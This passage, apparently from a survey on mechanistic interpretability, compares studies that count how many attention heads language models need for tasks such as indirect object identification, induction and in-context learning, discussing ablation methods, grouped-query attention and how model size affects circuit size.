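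These counts are small even in absolute terms. GPT-2 small, counted the same way, has about 32,000 edges, and the IOI circuit that Edge Pruning found in it has 1.2% of them, or roughly 390. The instruction circuit in CodeLlama-13B is less than three times as large, though the model has about 120 times as many edges. This shows that a circuit in a 13-billion-parameter model need not have tens of thousands of edges. It does not show how circuits grow with model size, because the tasks are different and Bhaskar and colleagues did not run the logic task on smaller models or IOI on the larger one.

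The edge counts also don't determine the number of heads, since a thousand edges could connect a few dozen heads or several hundred. Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only a small piece of the circuit. Head 8.16 attends from an operator ("and" or "or") to the token before it, and head 10.24 attends from the following operand back to the operator and reads the output of head 8.16. The researchers suggest that the two heads together evaluate the expression, but they did not verify this.

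Each CodeLlama run took about 35 hours on 32 high-end GPUs, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours for one circuit. This helps explain why comparisons across sizes have used smaller models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, published two years later, used about 736 GPU-hours for its main set of circuits and studied models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

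## How many top-ranked heads are enough to perform a task

Automatic searches return circuits made of edges, which don't directly show how many heads a task needs. Researchers can measure this more directly by ranking a model's heads by importance, letting only the top k contribute, and testing how well the model still does the task. The smallest k that reaches a chosen level of performance is a head count they could compare between a small model and a large one.

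### The procedure and the shape of the curve

The test has four steps:

1. Score every head separately, usually by activation patching, and rank the heads by score.
2. Choose a small k and let only the top k heads supply information about the task.
3. Measure accuracy, then repeat with larger values of k to draw a curve.
4. Read off the smallest k at which the curve passes a threshold, such as 80% or 99% of the full model's accuracy.

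Researchers carry out step 2 either by keeping the k heads and ablating all the others, or by restoring the k heads, which means patching their clean outputs into a corrupted run. The restoring test is usually easier to pass, because the other heads still run and can do any work that is the same for both prompts.

In both versions, k is only an upper limit on the number of heads the task needs. The ranking scores heads one at a time, so it ignores overlap between them. If the three highest-ranked heads all supply the same information, one of them might be enough, but all three count toward k before a lower-ranked head that supplies something different is included.

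As k, the number of top-ranked heads included, grows, accuracy tends to rise steeply and then flatten. In an invented example, each of the ten highest-ranked heads adds 0.3 to the logit difference and every later head adds 0.05. Without any of these heads, the wrong answer leads by less than 3 on 80% of prompts, by less than 4 on 95% and by less than 5 on 99%. The first ten heads add 3 in total, which gives 80% accuracy, while 95% takes 30 heads and 99% takes 50. Real prompts also differ in which heads they depend on, so the last few percent may need heads that the rest hardly use. Adding heads that work against the right answer can even lower accuracy.

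In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied models learning from labelled examples in the prompt. They measured how much each head's direct output changed the answer when the final sentence switched to the other class. In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads, the top 14 accounted for half of the total change and the top 46 for 80%. The first 14 therefore contributed an average of 3.6% each, and the next 32 only 0.9% each. In SmolLM3-3B, which has 576 heads, the top 8 accounted for half and the top 45 for 80%. Gao and Gao measured these contributions with the whole model running, so the figures don't show that 46 heads alone could produce 80% of the change.

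### Function vectors and preset head numbers

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, ranked heads in five models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They looked at in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", for instance, it should answer "slow". They scored each head as follows:

1. Run the model on 100 prompts with ten correct examples each, and average the head's output at the final token.
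2. Run the model on prompts whose examples have shuffled answers, such as "hot: small, big: cold", which hide the task.
3. Run the shuffled prompts again with the head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.

The rise in the right answer's probability is the head's causal indirect effect. If the right answer has a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.15 after the replacement, the effect is 0.05. Todd and colleagues ranked heads by their average indirect effect, which is the average over prompts and tasks. They then summed the average outputs of the top heads for one task and added this sum, which they called a function vector, to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model.

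The vector often made the model perform the task without examples. Across six tasks, it raised accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. With shuffled examples, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 90.8% for GPT-J and from 52.3% to 96.5% for Llama 2 70B. These accuracies cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten unshuffled examples.

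| Model | Heads in total | Heads used | Share | Largest effect of a single head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 448 | 10 | 2.2% | 0.053 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% | 0.047 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% | – |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% | 0.037 |

Todd and colleagues measured how performance changes with the number of heads only for GPT-J. Across 18 tasks, they varied the number of heads in the vector, and for most tasks the gains began to level off at about ten, though some tasks kept improving. For the other models, they raised the number roughly in proportion to the total number of heads, so this table doesn't show that a model ten times larger needs ten times as many. The 70B result shows that 100 heads are enough for 83.8% accuracy, but 15 might have done nearly as well. Testing this would require repeating the GPT-J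 measurement for each Llama 2 model.

The largest measured effect of a single head falls by about a fifth between Llama 2 7B and 70B, while the number of heads rises fivefold. This is consistent with larger models spreading the work over more heads, but it would not justify using 100 of them. If the effects of all the top heads shrank by the same proportion and simply added up, 26 heads in the 70B model would match 20 in the 7B.

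Higher starting accuracy may also explain part of the fall in the largest single-head effect, which is 30% smaller in Llama 2 70B than in GPT-J. On shuffled prompts, Llama 2 70B already scores 52%, compared with 39% for GPT-J, so it has about 22% less room to improve. This comparison is rough because the accuracies come from six tasks, while the effects come from a wider set of tasks that can differ between models.

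When Todd and colleagues added the function vector in late layers, its effect dropped to almost nothing. They concluded that the vector triggers later components that carry out the task. The ten heads in GPT-J are therefore enough to specify the task, but they rely on the rest of the model, running normally, to find the answer.

Later researchers kept the ranking but did not always ask the same question. Yin and Steinhardt also fixed the share of heads in advance. Others have used a search to choose the number, or have found heads that carry task information but don't rank highly as function vector heads.

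### Minimum sufficient head circuits in Gemma-9B

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, proposed a definition of the smallest sufficient set of heads that allows for redundancy. They look for the smallest set from which any K heads can restore the model's performance to a threshold while the heads outside the set keep running. The threshold depends on a second number, ε:

threshold = score without the critical layers + ε × (full score − score without the critical layers)

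Any ten heads satisfy the condition when K is 10, because restoring all ten gives back the full model. Chowdhary and colleagues therefore also require that the model do poorly without the set.

Their search first removes heads in groups of five neighbouring layers and keeps the quarter of layers whose removal does the most damage. It then draws random subsets of the heads in those layers. If the worst subset falls short of the threshold, the search discards the heads in that subset. Otherwise, it tries subsets half as large, down to size K.

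Chowdhary and colleagues ran this on Gemma-9B with three tasks, which required telling correct from incorrect grammar, arithmetic equations and short word problems. They set K to 10 and ε to 0.25. For arithmetic, the full model scored 0.99 and the model without the critical layers scored 0.55, so the threshold was 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.44 = 0.66, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The score comes from a simple classifier that the researchers trained on the model's final layer, so it measures whether that layer contains the information, not whether the model answers correctly.

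The number ten is an input to this method, as the number of heads is for function vectors. Chowdhary and colleagues report where the selected heads lie and how often each appeared over 20 runs, but not how many heads a circuit contains. Grammar relied mostly on layers 0–6, word problems on layers 0–3 and 11–20, and arithmetic on heads throughout the model. The selected heads varied between runs, which the researchers take as a sign that several equally good circuits may exist for each task. This variation is evidence of redundancy in a 9-billion-parameter model, but it can't show whether a smaller Gemma model would need fewer heads.

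### Filter heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) let their search determine the number of heads. They studied how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model picks items from a list, such as the one fruit among several objects. Certain heads in the middle layers, which they call filter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the item that fits.

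To test what information these heads carry, they took two prompts with different lists, one asking for a fruit and the other for a vehicle. They saved the heads' query vectors from the fruit prompt and patched them into the vehicle prompt. If the queries encode the criterion "is a fruit", the model should pick the fruit from the vehicle prompt's list.

Patching a single head often failed to change the answer, because other filter heads and backup mechanisms counteracted the patch. Ranking heads one by one would have been unreliable, so the researchers trained a mask over all the heads at once. The mask determines whether each head uses the query from the fruit prompt or the original one. They trained it to make the model choose the new target, with a penalty for selecting many heads.

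For picking one object from a list, the mask selected 79 of the model's 5,120 heads (1.5%). Patching them made the model choose the target in 86.3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for 79 function vector heads and 0% for 79 random heads. The function vector ranking would therefore have missed this mechanism. Patching the same 79 heads also worked when the criterion was a person's profession (83.6%), but it worked less well for nationality (50.4%) and hardly at all for rhymes (4.1%).

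Sen Sharma and colleagues repeated the search for six tasks. They then blocked the selected heads from bringing any information to the end of the prompt, apart from that at the start-of-text token, and tested the model on questions it had previously answered correctly:

| Task | Heads selected | Share of all heads | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the matching item | 79 | 1.5% | 22.5% |
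| The same, as multiple choice | 45 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Pick the first match | 81 | 1.6% | 13.1% |
| Pick the last match | 145 | 2.8% | 9.2% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 1.3% | 89.8% |
| Check whether a match exists | 21 | 0.4% | 98.6% |

Blocking the same number of random heads left accuracy at 97% or more in every task. The selected heads are clearly important for the four picking tasks. Although these tasks are closely related, the number of selected heads varies threefold among them.

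The smallest number in the table, 21 heads for checking whether a match exists, is not the size of a small circuit. Patching these heads had little effect, and the model performed almost as well without them, so the search probably missed the main mechanism for this task.

Patching the filter heads has almost no effect when the question comes before the list. The model can then store whether each item matches as it reads the list, and use that information at the end. The 79 heads are enough to redirect the choice when the question comes after the list, with every other head still running.

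### A circuit for learning labels from examples

Gao and Gao used the stricter test, in which most heads outside the chosen set lose their normal output. Their prompts contained short sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant remarks and "bar" for complaints, followed by an unlabelled sentence. They mainly tested Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

The circuit works like a lookup table. "Writer" heads store the class of each example sentence at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, "reader" heads compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy the labels that match. "Copier" heads in the last layers use the readers' output to raise the label's score. "Brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label, which offsets the readers' bias toward recent examples.

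Gao and Gao measured performance by the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. At the last position of the prompt, they kept the named heads and the late MLPs and replaced the output of every other head. They used both mean and resample ablation, taking the replacement values from similar prompts.

In Qwen3-4B, the researchers started with 67 heads that fill known roles. They then removed the remaining heads one at a time and added 12 of those whose removal hurt most. They report that these 79 heads alone kept about 60% of the full model's margin. The share ranged from about half to about three-quarters, depending on the labels and replacement values used in the test.

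Two further rounds of removal, using prompts with meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", added 110 heads, for a total of 189. On prompts with arbitrary labels, these 189 heads alone produced more than twice the full model's margin, because many of the heads outside the set had been reducing it. A set that exactly matched the full model would probably have between 79 and 189 heads.

Gao and Gao found that 107 attention heads in SmolLM3-3B and 111 in Llama-3.2-3B did at least as well alone as the full model, while random sets of the same size did much worse. They started with 95 and 94 heads with known roles, respectively, then added 12 and 17 whose individual removal lowered the margin by more than 0.03. The sets are sufficient by this test, but no one has shown that they are minimal.

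The test covers only the last position of the prompt. The model runs as normal at every earlier position, so the heads that store the examples are never tested without the others. The model could need more heads if the test covered all positions.

Whether a set of heads looks sufficient can depend on the replacement values. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, the 67 original heads kept none of the margin and did no better than random heads. An early version of the test took replacement values from a prompt with the same sentences and the same correct mapping but different labels, which gave the model outside help. On one kind of label, the 79-head set's margin was 0.49 above the full model's in that version, but 0.28 below it after the error was corrected.

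It is only partly clear why the model uses so many heads. No head in Qwen3-4B directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. If this limit were the only reason, a much smaller circuit would be enough if its heads had stronger outputs. Gao and Gao tested this by disabling 17 of 20 reader heads and multiplying the output of the other three by four. Disabling the 17 heads had lowered the margin by 0.89 on one set of labels and 0.50 on another. Amplifying the other three reduced these losses only to 0.46 and 0.44, so the disabled heads evidently carry information that those three lack.

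Gao and Gao also trained a tiny model with 32 heads on a synthetic version of the task. It needed only one or two readers because its heads write strongly enough for so few to suffice. But the model performs only this task, so we can't attribute the difference from Qwen3-4B to size alone.

### Readers at four sizes of Qwen3

The same work includes a comparison within one family, although by a different method. Gao and Gao removed each head in the upper part of four Qwen3 models, one at a time, and called it a reader if the margin fell by a statistically detectable amount:

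| Model | Heads tested | Readers | Share of heads tested | Largest reader's effect, as share of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 288 | 70 | 24% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 288 | 48 | 17% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 640 | 89 | 14% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 640 | 103 | 16% | 15% |

Gao and Gao conclude that a bigger model spreads the reading over more heads. The largest reader's shrinking share supports this and is consistent with the smaller top effect in Llama 2 70B. The number of readers is less clear evidence. It falls by about a third from 0.6B to 1.7B, which have the same layout, and rises by 16% from 4B to 8B, which also share a layout. Most of the overall increase comes between 1.7B and 4B, where the number of heads tested also more than doubles.

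Statistical detection is also a weak basis for counting heads. With 95% confidence intervals, about 7 of 288 heads and 16 of 640 could count as readers by chance even if none had any effect. More prompts would narrow the intervals and could add heads with very small effects. Since the researchers never kept only these heads and disabled the rest at all four sizes, the table doesn't show how many are enough.

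### Why the counts differ more than tenfold

The counts that come with an actual test of the chosen heads run from 10 to 189:

| Model | Heads in total | How researchers chose the heads | Standard reached | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B), Todd and colleagues | 448 | Average indirect effect | Gains level off on most tasks | 10 | 2.2% |
| Llama 70B, Sen Sharma and colleagues | 5,120 | Trained mask | Redirects 86% of choices | 79 | 1.5% |
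| Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao | 1,152 | Known roles, then removal one by one | About 60% of margin | 79 | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao | 1,152 | The same, plus heads for word labels | Above full margin | 189 | 16.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B, Gao and Gao | 576 | Known roles, then removal one by one | Above full margin | 107 | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao | 672 | Known roles, then removal one by one | Above full margin | 111 | 16.5% |

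Model size can't explain this range, since the largest count comes from a 4-billion-parameter model and the smallest from one with 6 billion. A more likely cause is how each experiment treats the other heads. In GPT-J and the 70B Llama, a few heads supply one piece of information, either the task or the selection criterion, and the intact model does everything else. In the three smaller models, the chosen heads have to do nearly all the attention work at the last position. The count also depends on the standard for "enough", as the two rows for Qwen3-4B show.

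The breadth of a task should also affect how many heads it needs. *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 2 7B as it reasoned in writing about invented creatures. The model has to work out whether Max is bright, given that every lempus is a tumpus, every tumpus is bright and Max is a lempus. The researchers divided its reasoning into ten steps, each involving a decision, the copying of a statement or an inference.

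A small loss of accuracy at each step compounds over such a chain. If the ten steps succeed independently and all must be correct, 95% accuracy per step gives only 60% overall, and 90% overall requires about 99% per step. The head set would then have to be large enough to reach the flat part of the curve, where each extra point of accuracy takes the most additional heads.

The increase is smaller than this calculation suggests, for two reasons that Dutta and colleagues found. The heads used for different kinds of step overlap considerably, so a circuit for the whole chain needn't be as large as the separate circuits combined. The model also draws its answer from several places at once, including the original question and its own written reasoning, so an error in one step doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong.

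None of these studies used the same ranking and threshold to measure how many top-ranked heads are enough at two sizes of one model family. The Qwen3 models would suit this comparison well because each pair with a shared layout has the same number of heads, but the keep-only test has so far covered just the 4B model.

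## How many heads must be removed to break a task

Removing attention heads shows how many a model can lose before it fails at a task, while keeping or restoring them shows how many are enough to perform it. Removal is easier to repeat across models, and researchers have used it to compare several sizes of the same model family.

### Greedy ablation and heads-to-80%

The usual procedure is greedy ablation, which removes the most important heads first:

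1. Measure how well the intact model does the task.
2. Score every head separately, for example by the damage that ablating it causes, and rank the heads.
3. Ablate the top head, then the top two together, then the top three, and measure the damage each time.
4. Stop when the damage reaches a threshold.

Damage is the share of the original performance that the model has lost:

damage = (performance before − performance after) / performance before

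Suppose a model starts with a logit difference of 4. Removing the top head lowers it to 3 (25% damage), removing the top two lowers it to 1.8 (55%), and removing the top three lowers it to 0.6 (85%), so the heads-to-80% count is 3. Damage exceeds 100% if the model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one, because the logit difference is then negative.

A smaller set of heads might do the same damage, since the procedure removes heads in ranked order and doesn't try other combinations. Two heads that back each other up both rank near the bottom, so the procedure reaches them only after many removals that have little effect. Self-repair can raise the number of removals in the same way.

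The count can also be much smaller than the number of heads in the circuit. If eight heads pass information to three others, and the model has no other route to the answer, removing those three breaks the task even though the circuit has eleven heads. Heads-to-80% depends more on the size of a circuit's narrowest stage than on its total size.

### Six models and three tasks

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh measured heads-to-80% in three Pythia models and three models from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. The tasks were IOI, induction on random tokens, and factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". One version of factual recall used all the facts that the model being tested could recall, and the other used only the facts that every model in its family could recall.

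| Model | Heads in total | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knows | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen2.5 models break after fewer removals on every task. Within each family, the effect of size is less clear.

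On IOI, the Pythia counts fall from 5 to 2 and then rise to 3. Before any heads were removed, these models' average logit differences were only 0.29, 0.41 and 0.55, which makes the right name about 1.3 to 1.7 times as likely as the wrong one. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, measured 4.00 for Pythia-1B on similar sentences, a ratio of about 55. In Venkatesh's Pythia-160M, 80% damage requires lowering the logit difference by only 0.23. Breaking the task might take more removals in a model with a larger initial logit difference.

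The number of heads that must be removed to break a task might also depend on how performance is measured. Xu removed five S-inhibition heads from OLMoE 1B-7B, which cut its logit difference by 76%, from 3.95 to 0.95, but the model still chose the right name as often as before.

Pythia-160M has no usable induction score because it predicted the repeated token worse than random guessing would, so only the 1.4B and 6.9B Pythia models can be compared. Between those two, the number of heads that had to be removed rose from 22 to 28, but the total number of heads grew 2.7 times, so the share removed fell from 5.7% to 2.7%. In Qwen2.5, the number that had to be removed tripled between the 0.5B and 1.5B models, which have the same total number of heads.

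For factual recall, the trend depends on which facts are tested. On the facts each Pythia model could recall, the number of heads that must be removed falls steeply with size, from 135 to 36 to 4. On the facts all three models could recall, it goes from 135 to 50 to 93, so the largest model needs almost twice as many removals as the middle one. The second test uses shared facts because larger models recall more facts, and the extra ones tend to be harder. Pythia-6.9B recalled 357 of the 493 facts in the collection and Pythia-160M recalled 91, but only 84 were common to all three models. The 6.9B model's average lead for the right answer was 0.65 on its own set and 1.10 on the shared set, so its own set included many answers that a small disturbance could overturn.

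The shared facts are better for comparing model sizes because every model gets the same questions. But a 160-million-parameter model already knows these facts, and they may be unusually robust in a large model.

Venkatesh's results for Pythia-6.9B are also hard to reconcile with each other. Removing all the heads in layer 16 reportedly eliminated all accuracy on the model's own facts, while removing the heads in any single layer caused no more than 30% damage on the shared ones. The shared facts are a subset of the model's own facts, so a model that gets all its own facts wrong must get the shared ones wrong too. Both figures can be right only if the two tests differed in some other way, such as using different samples of facts.

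Venkatesh also gives two figures for the number of ablations needed to break factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, eight in one part of the text and one in the table. Venkatesh describes a "phase transition" between the 0.5B and 1.5B models, in which factual recall collapses into a single bottleneck. If eight is correct, the number of heads did fall sharply, but if one is correct, it stayed the same and the critical head only moved from layer 4 to layer 0.

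### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

Venkatesh attributes the difference between the families to the design of their attention layers. Pythia uses standard multi-head attention, in which every head has its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention. If r query heads share one set of keys and values (a key-value head), query head i computes

output = softmax(Qᵢ · K_g / √d) · V_g, where g = i / r, rounded down

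Here d is the number of entries in each query, and softmax turns the match scores into attention shares that add up to 1. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads in each layer, so r is 6. Query heads 0 to 5 use key-value head 0, and query heads 6 to 11 use key-value head 1. This saves memory because, while generating text, the model stores only a sixth as many keys and values as it would if each query head had its own key-value head.

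Venkatesh argues that sharing creates bottlenecks, because all the information that six query heads collect passes through one set of values. Damage to those values therefore affects all six heads. Venkatesh concludes that attention design is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is, and that large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to interpret than researchers assume.

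The Qwen2.5 and Pythia counts use different units. Venkatesh ablates by setting values to zero, which silences every query head that depends on those values. One ablation therefore removes six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5 but only one in Pythia. The lists of top heads reflect this, since the five most important heads for IOI in each Qwen2.5 model all share one key-value head.

Counting query heads in both families gives a different comparison:

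| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5, 2, 3 | 7, 6, 7 |
| Induction | over 20, 22, 28 | up to 14, 36, 42 |
| Shared facts | 135, 50, 93 | 7, 6, 7 |

The Qwen2.5 figures for induction are upper limits, because some of the ablated heads may have belonged to the same group. By this count, Qwen2.5 has no advantage on IOI and perhaps none on induction, though the gap on shared facts remains large. Someone who wants to switch a behaviour off may reasonably care only that one intervention is enough, but that doesn't mean the model uses fewer query heads for the task. A researcher could test this by zeroing each query head's output separately, which is possible in both designs.

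Gao and Gao removed single query heads from Qwen3-4B, which also uses grouped-query attention, and found no such bottleneck in label reading. However, they tested only the upper part of the model.

A second problem is the location of the critical heads. In each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, IOI and factual recall depend on the same key-value head in layer 0, the first attention layer. The most important query head in the 1.5B model is 0.6 for both tasks. In the 7B model it is 0.1 for IOI and 0.0 for factual recall, and these two heads share their keys and values. Choosing between two names and recalling a capital city have little in common, so a head that ruins both when removed may supply something every task needs, such as basic processing of the input tokens.

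In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. Removing four particular heads in layer 0 lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, and removing all 16 heads in the layer lowered it to 13%. Task accuracy barely distinguishes the two removals, but removing all 16 heads severely damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. It raised the loss on such text from 1.71 to 3.96, while removing only the four raised it to 1.82.

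Xu found a similar problem when testing OLMo 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on sequences such as days of the week. Removing five selected heads, concentrated in layer 0, reduced accuracy by 81 percentage points, compared with an average of 58 points for five random heads from the same layers.

As a control, Venkatesh ablated a randomly chosen head in a middle layer, which caused no damage and sometimes improved performance. This rules out that zeroing just any head would break the model, but it doesn't show whether the layer-0 head is specific to the task. Testing that would require checking whether the model still predicts ordinary text well without the layer-0 head.

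Zeroing a head makes the problem worse, since later layers may rely on its average output even when it carries no information about the task. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) therefore uses mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average. Doing this to the first layer's heads in the paper's small model barely changed the error. The same test on layer 0 of Qwen2.5 would show whether its critical head carries information that varies between prompts.

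Venkatesh also presents the stability of the Qwen2.5 circuits as an advantage, since the same head ranks first for both sets of facts. A head that supports all processing would also rank first for both. Other methods also find circuits with widely shared heads. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), three heads of Llama-3.2-3B appeared in the circuits for all six tasks tested, and one of them mostly attended to the start of the text.

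The infrastructure explanation doesn't account for every case. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the critical head for IOI is in the last layer and the critical head for factual recall is in layer 4, so a single general-purpose head can't explain both.

Even if the concentration is real, its cause is uncertain. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The prompts differed too, with Pythia completing plain sentences and Qwen2.5 answering in a question-and-answer format. Isolating the effect of attention design would require two models trained identically except that one shares its keys and values.

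Multi-head latent attention, another design that shares information between heads, compresses the information for all keys and values in a layer into one short vector. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 114-million-parameter model with this design and detected five induction heads, all in layer 12 of 24. They suggest that the shared vector pushes these heads into one layer, but the evidence is limited because they trained no matching model with standard attention. Five is also not an unusually small number of induction heads.

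### Induction circuits of 3 to 11 heads

Xu's induction counts in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* are much lower than Venkatesh's for Pythia. The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing a random pair A B, some filler and then A again. The model should predict B.

Xu selected heads by how selectively they attend to B. Selectivity is the attention a head gives to B divided by what B would get if the head spread its attention evenly. With 256 tokens, an even share is about 0.4%, so the usual cut-off of 50 times means that B receives around 20% of the head's attention. Xu then removed all the selected heads together and measured how often B was still the model's top prediction:

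| Model | Heads in total | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M (retrained) | 144 | 6 | 16.1% | 0.85% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 2 | 4.7% | 0.05% |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 11 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 4 | 4.80% | 0% |

For the two smallest models, Xu chose the heads by a related method instead of the fixed cut-off. Only three of the six heads removed from GPT-2 were induction heads, and removing any one of the other three alone had little effect. Xu puts GPT-2's circuit at 3 to 6 heads, depending on the threshold.

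OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only eight of them. The model has 7 billion parameters in total but uses about 1 billion per token. It has the same number of attention heads as OLMo 1B and a similar induction circuit. Adding parameters as experts therefore does not necessarily spread a behaviour over more heads.

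Xu concludes that induction takes 3 to 11 heads across this range and that the number grows more slowly than the total number of heads. The Pythia figures alone don't show this, since the count rises from 2 to 11 and then falls to 3 as the models get larger. It follows the total number of heads (144, 384 and 128) rather than the number of parameters, and from 160M to 410M it grows faster than that total.

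Chance differences between training runs also affect the count. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter retrieval model six times with different random starting values. The same method found four heads in two of the runs, five in three and six in one. With only one trained model per size, a difference of one or two heads is weak evidence that scale affects the count.

The low accuracies are a more serious weakness. OLMo 1B got about 20 of the 2,000 sequences right before the removal and one afterwards, so its 95% drop is a loss of only 19 sequences. Removing random heads from the same layers raised the number to 44. In Pythia-1B, Xu removed several random sets matched to an 11-head version of the circuit. Accuracy afterwards ranged from 0.65% to 36%, compared with 4.05% for the intact model. The lowest is an 84% drop, so one random set would have passed an 80% damage test.

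The counts also leave out the mechanism's earlier stage, the previous token heads that induction heads depend on. In Pythia-1B, Xu found eight strong previous token heads, all separate from the three induction heads. Removing those eight also eliminated induction. A circuit that includes both stages therefore has at least 11 heads, although removing the three induction heads is nearly enough to break it.

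### Why one study finds 3 heads and another 28

Pythia-160M is the only model in both studies, and their results for it conflict. Xu nearly eliminated its induction ability by removing two heads, while Venkatesh found that it had no induction ability to begin with. The two sets of random sequences must have differed enough to change the result for a model that can barely do the task.

For the larger models, the main difference between the studies is probably how they measured performance. Venkatesh used the loss, which depends on how much probability the model gives the right token. Pythia-1.4B's loss was 5.85 better than random guessing, which makes the right token about 345 times as likely as chance. If 80% damage means losing 80% of that advantage, reaching it requires removing enough heads to bring the right token down to about three times chance. Xu counted only whether the right token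 came first. The right token can lose first place while it is still hundreds of times as likely as chance, and further removals then don't affect the score.

The number of heads that must be removed also depends on how they are chosen. For induction, Venkatesh scored heads by their attention to the right token, but a head can attend strongly to that token while contributing little to the answer. Removing such a head adds one to the count and does little to break the task. In Pythia-410M, Xu first chose six heads using a general measure of activity, and removing them reduced accuracy by 43%. Removing three better-chosen heads reduced it by 77%.

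Differences between the models may explain part of the gap. The closest match is between Pythia-410M, where Xu's study had to remove 11 heads, and Pythia-1.4B, where Venkatesh's had to remove 22. The two models have the same number of layers and heads, but it isn't possible to tell how much of the doubling comes from model size and how much from the method.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used transformers' weights to work out which heads can pass information to each other, then grouped the heads into communities. One community contained all five induction heads and two of the three name movers from the IOI circuit, and removing it reduced the model's copying from context by 94.7%. Wang removed the whole community at once, so the result doesn't show how few heads must be removed to break copying.

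Wang also found that deleting just two dimensions of the residual stream destroyed 82–96% of induction ability in six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Many heads may take part in induction but rely on the same few dimensions, which counting heads wouldn't reveal.

The answer changes again if the task is learning from examples in the prompt, which researchers have often attributed to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of the heads in 12 models. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, if the top function vector heads stayed in place. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally. Induction head counts may therefore describe how small models learn from examples, but not large ones.

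### Removing hundreds of heads from StarCoder2

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) removed far more heads in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. They studied the 3, 7 and 15 billion parameter versions of StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code. The models had to fill in missing pieces of real Java programs, such as a text string or the end of a line.

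The researchers trained a classifier to predict from a model's attention patterns whether its answer would be right. They then ranked the heads by SHAP value, which measures how much each head's pattern pushed the classifier towards "right" (positive) or "wrong" (negative). Starting from either end of the ranking, they zeroed between 1 and 800 heads and retested the model on 1,000 questions it had answered correctly and 1,000 it had answered incorrectly.

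Removing a few heads often helped. In the 15B model, it produced a net gain of up to 271 correct answers on line endings. Beyond a certain number of removals, accuracy collapsed, and the model got everything wrong:

| Task and ranking | 3B model (720 heads) | 7B model (1,152 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Text strings, positive heads first | 200 (28%) | about 200 (17%) |
| Text strings, negative heads first | 100 (14%) | about 200 (17%) |
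| Line endings, positive heads first | 400 (56%) | about 400 (35%) |
| Line endings, negative heads first | 200 (28%) | about 400 (35%) |

Katzy and colleagues show the 15B results only as curves. Between 3B and 7B, the threshold stays the same for positive heads and doubles for negative ones, so only the negative ranking suggests that the larger model can lose more heads before the task breaks. All the thresholds are 100, 200 or 400, so a doubling may be a single step in the test.

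These numbers are far higher than Venkatesh's, largely because the ranking serves a different purpose. A head that does the same essential work for right and wrong answers doesn't help the classifier tell them apart, so it can rank near zero and remain in the model after hundreds of other heads are removed. The thresholds show how many heads the models can lose in this particular order, and a better-targeted search could probably break them by removing far fewer.

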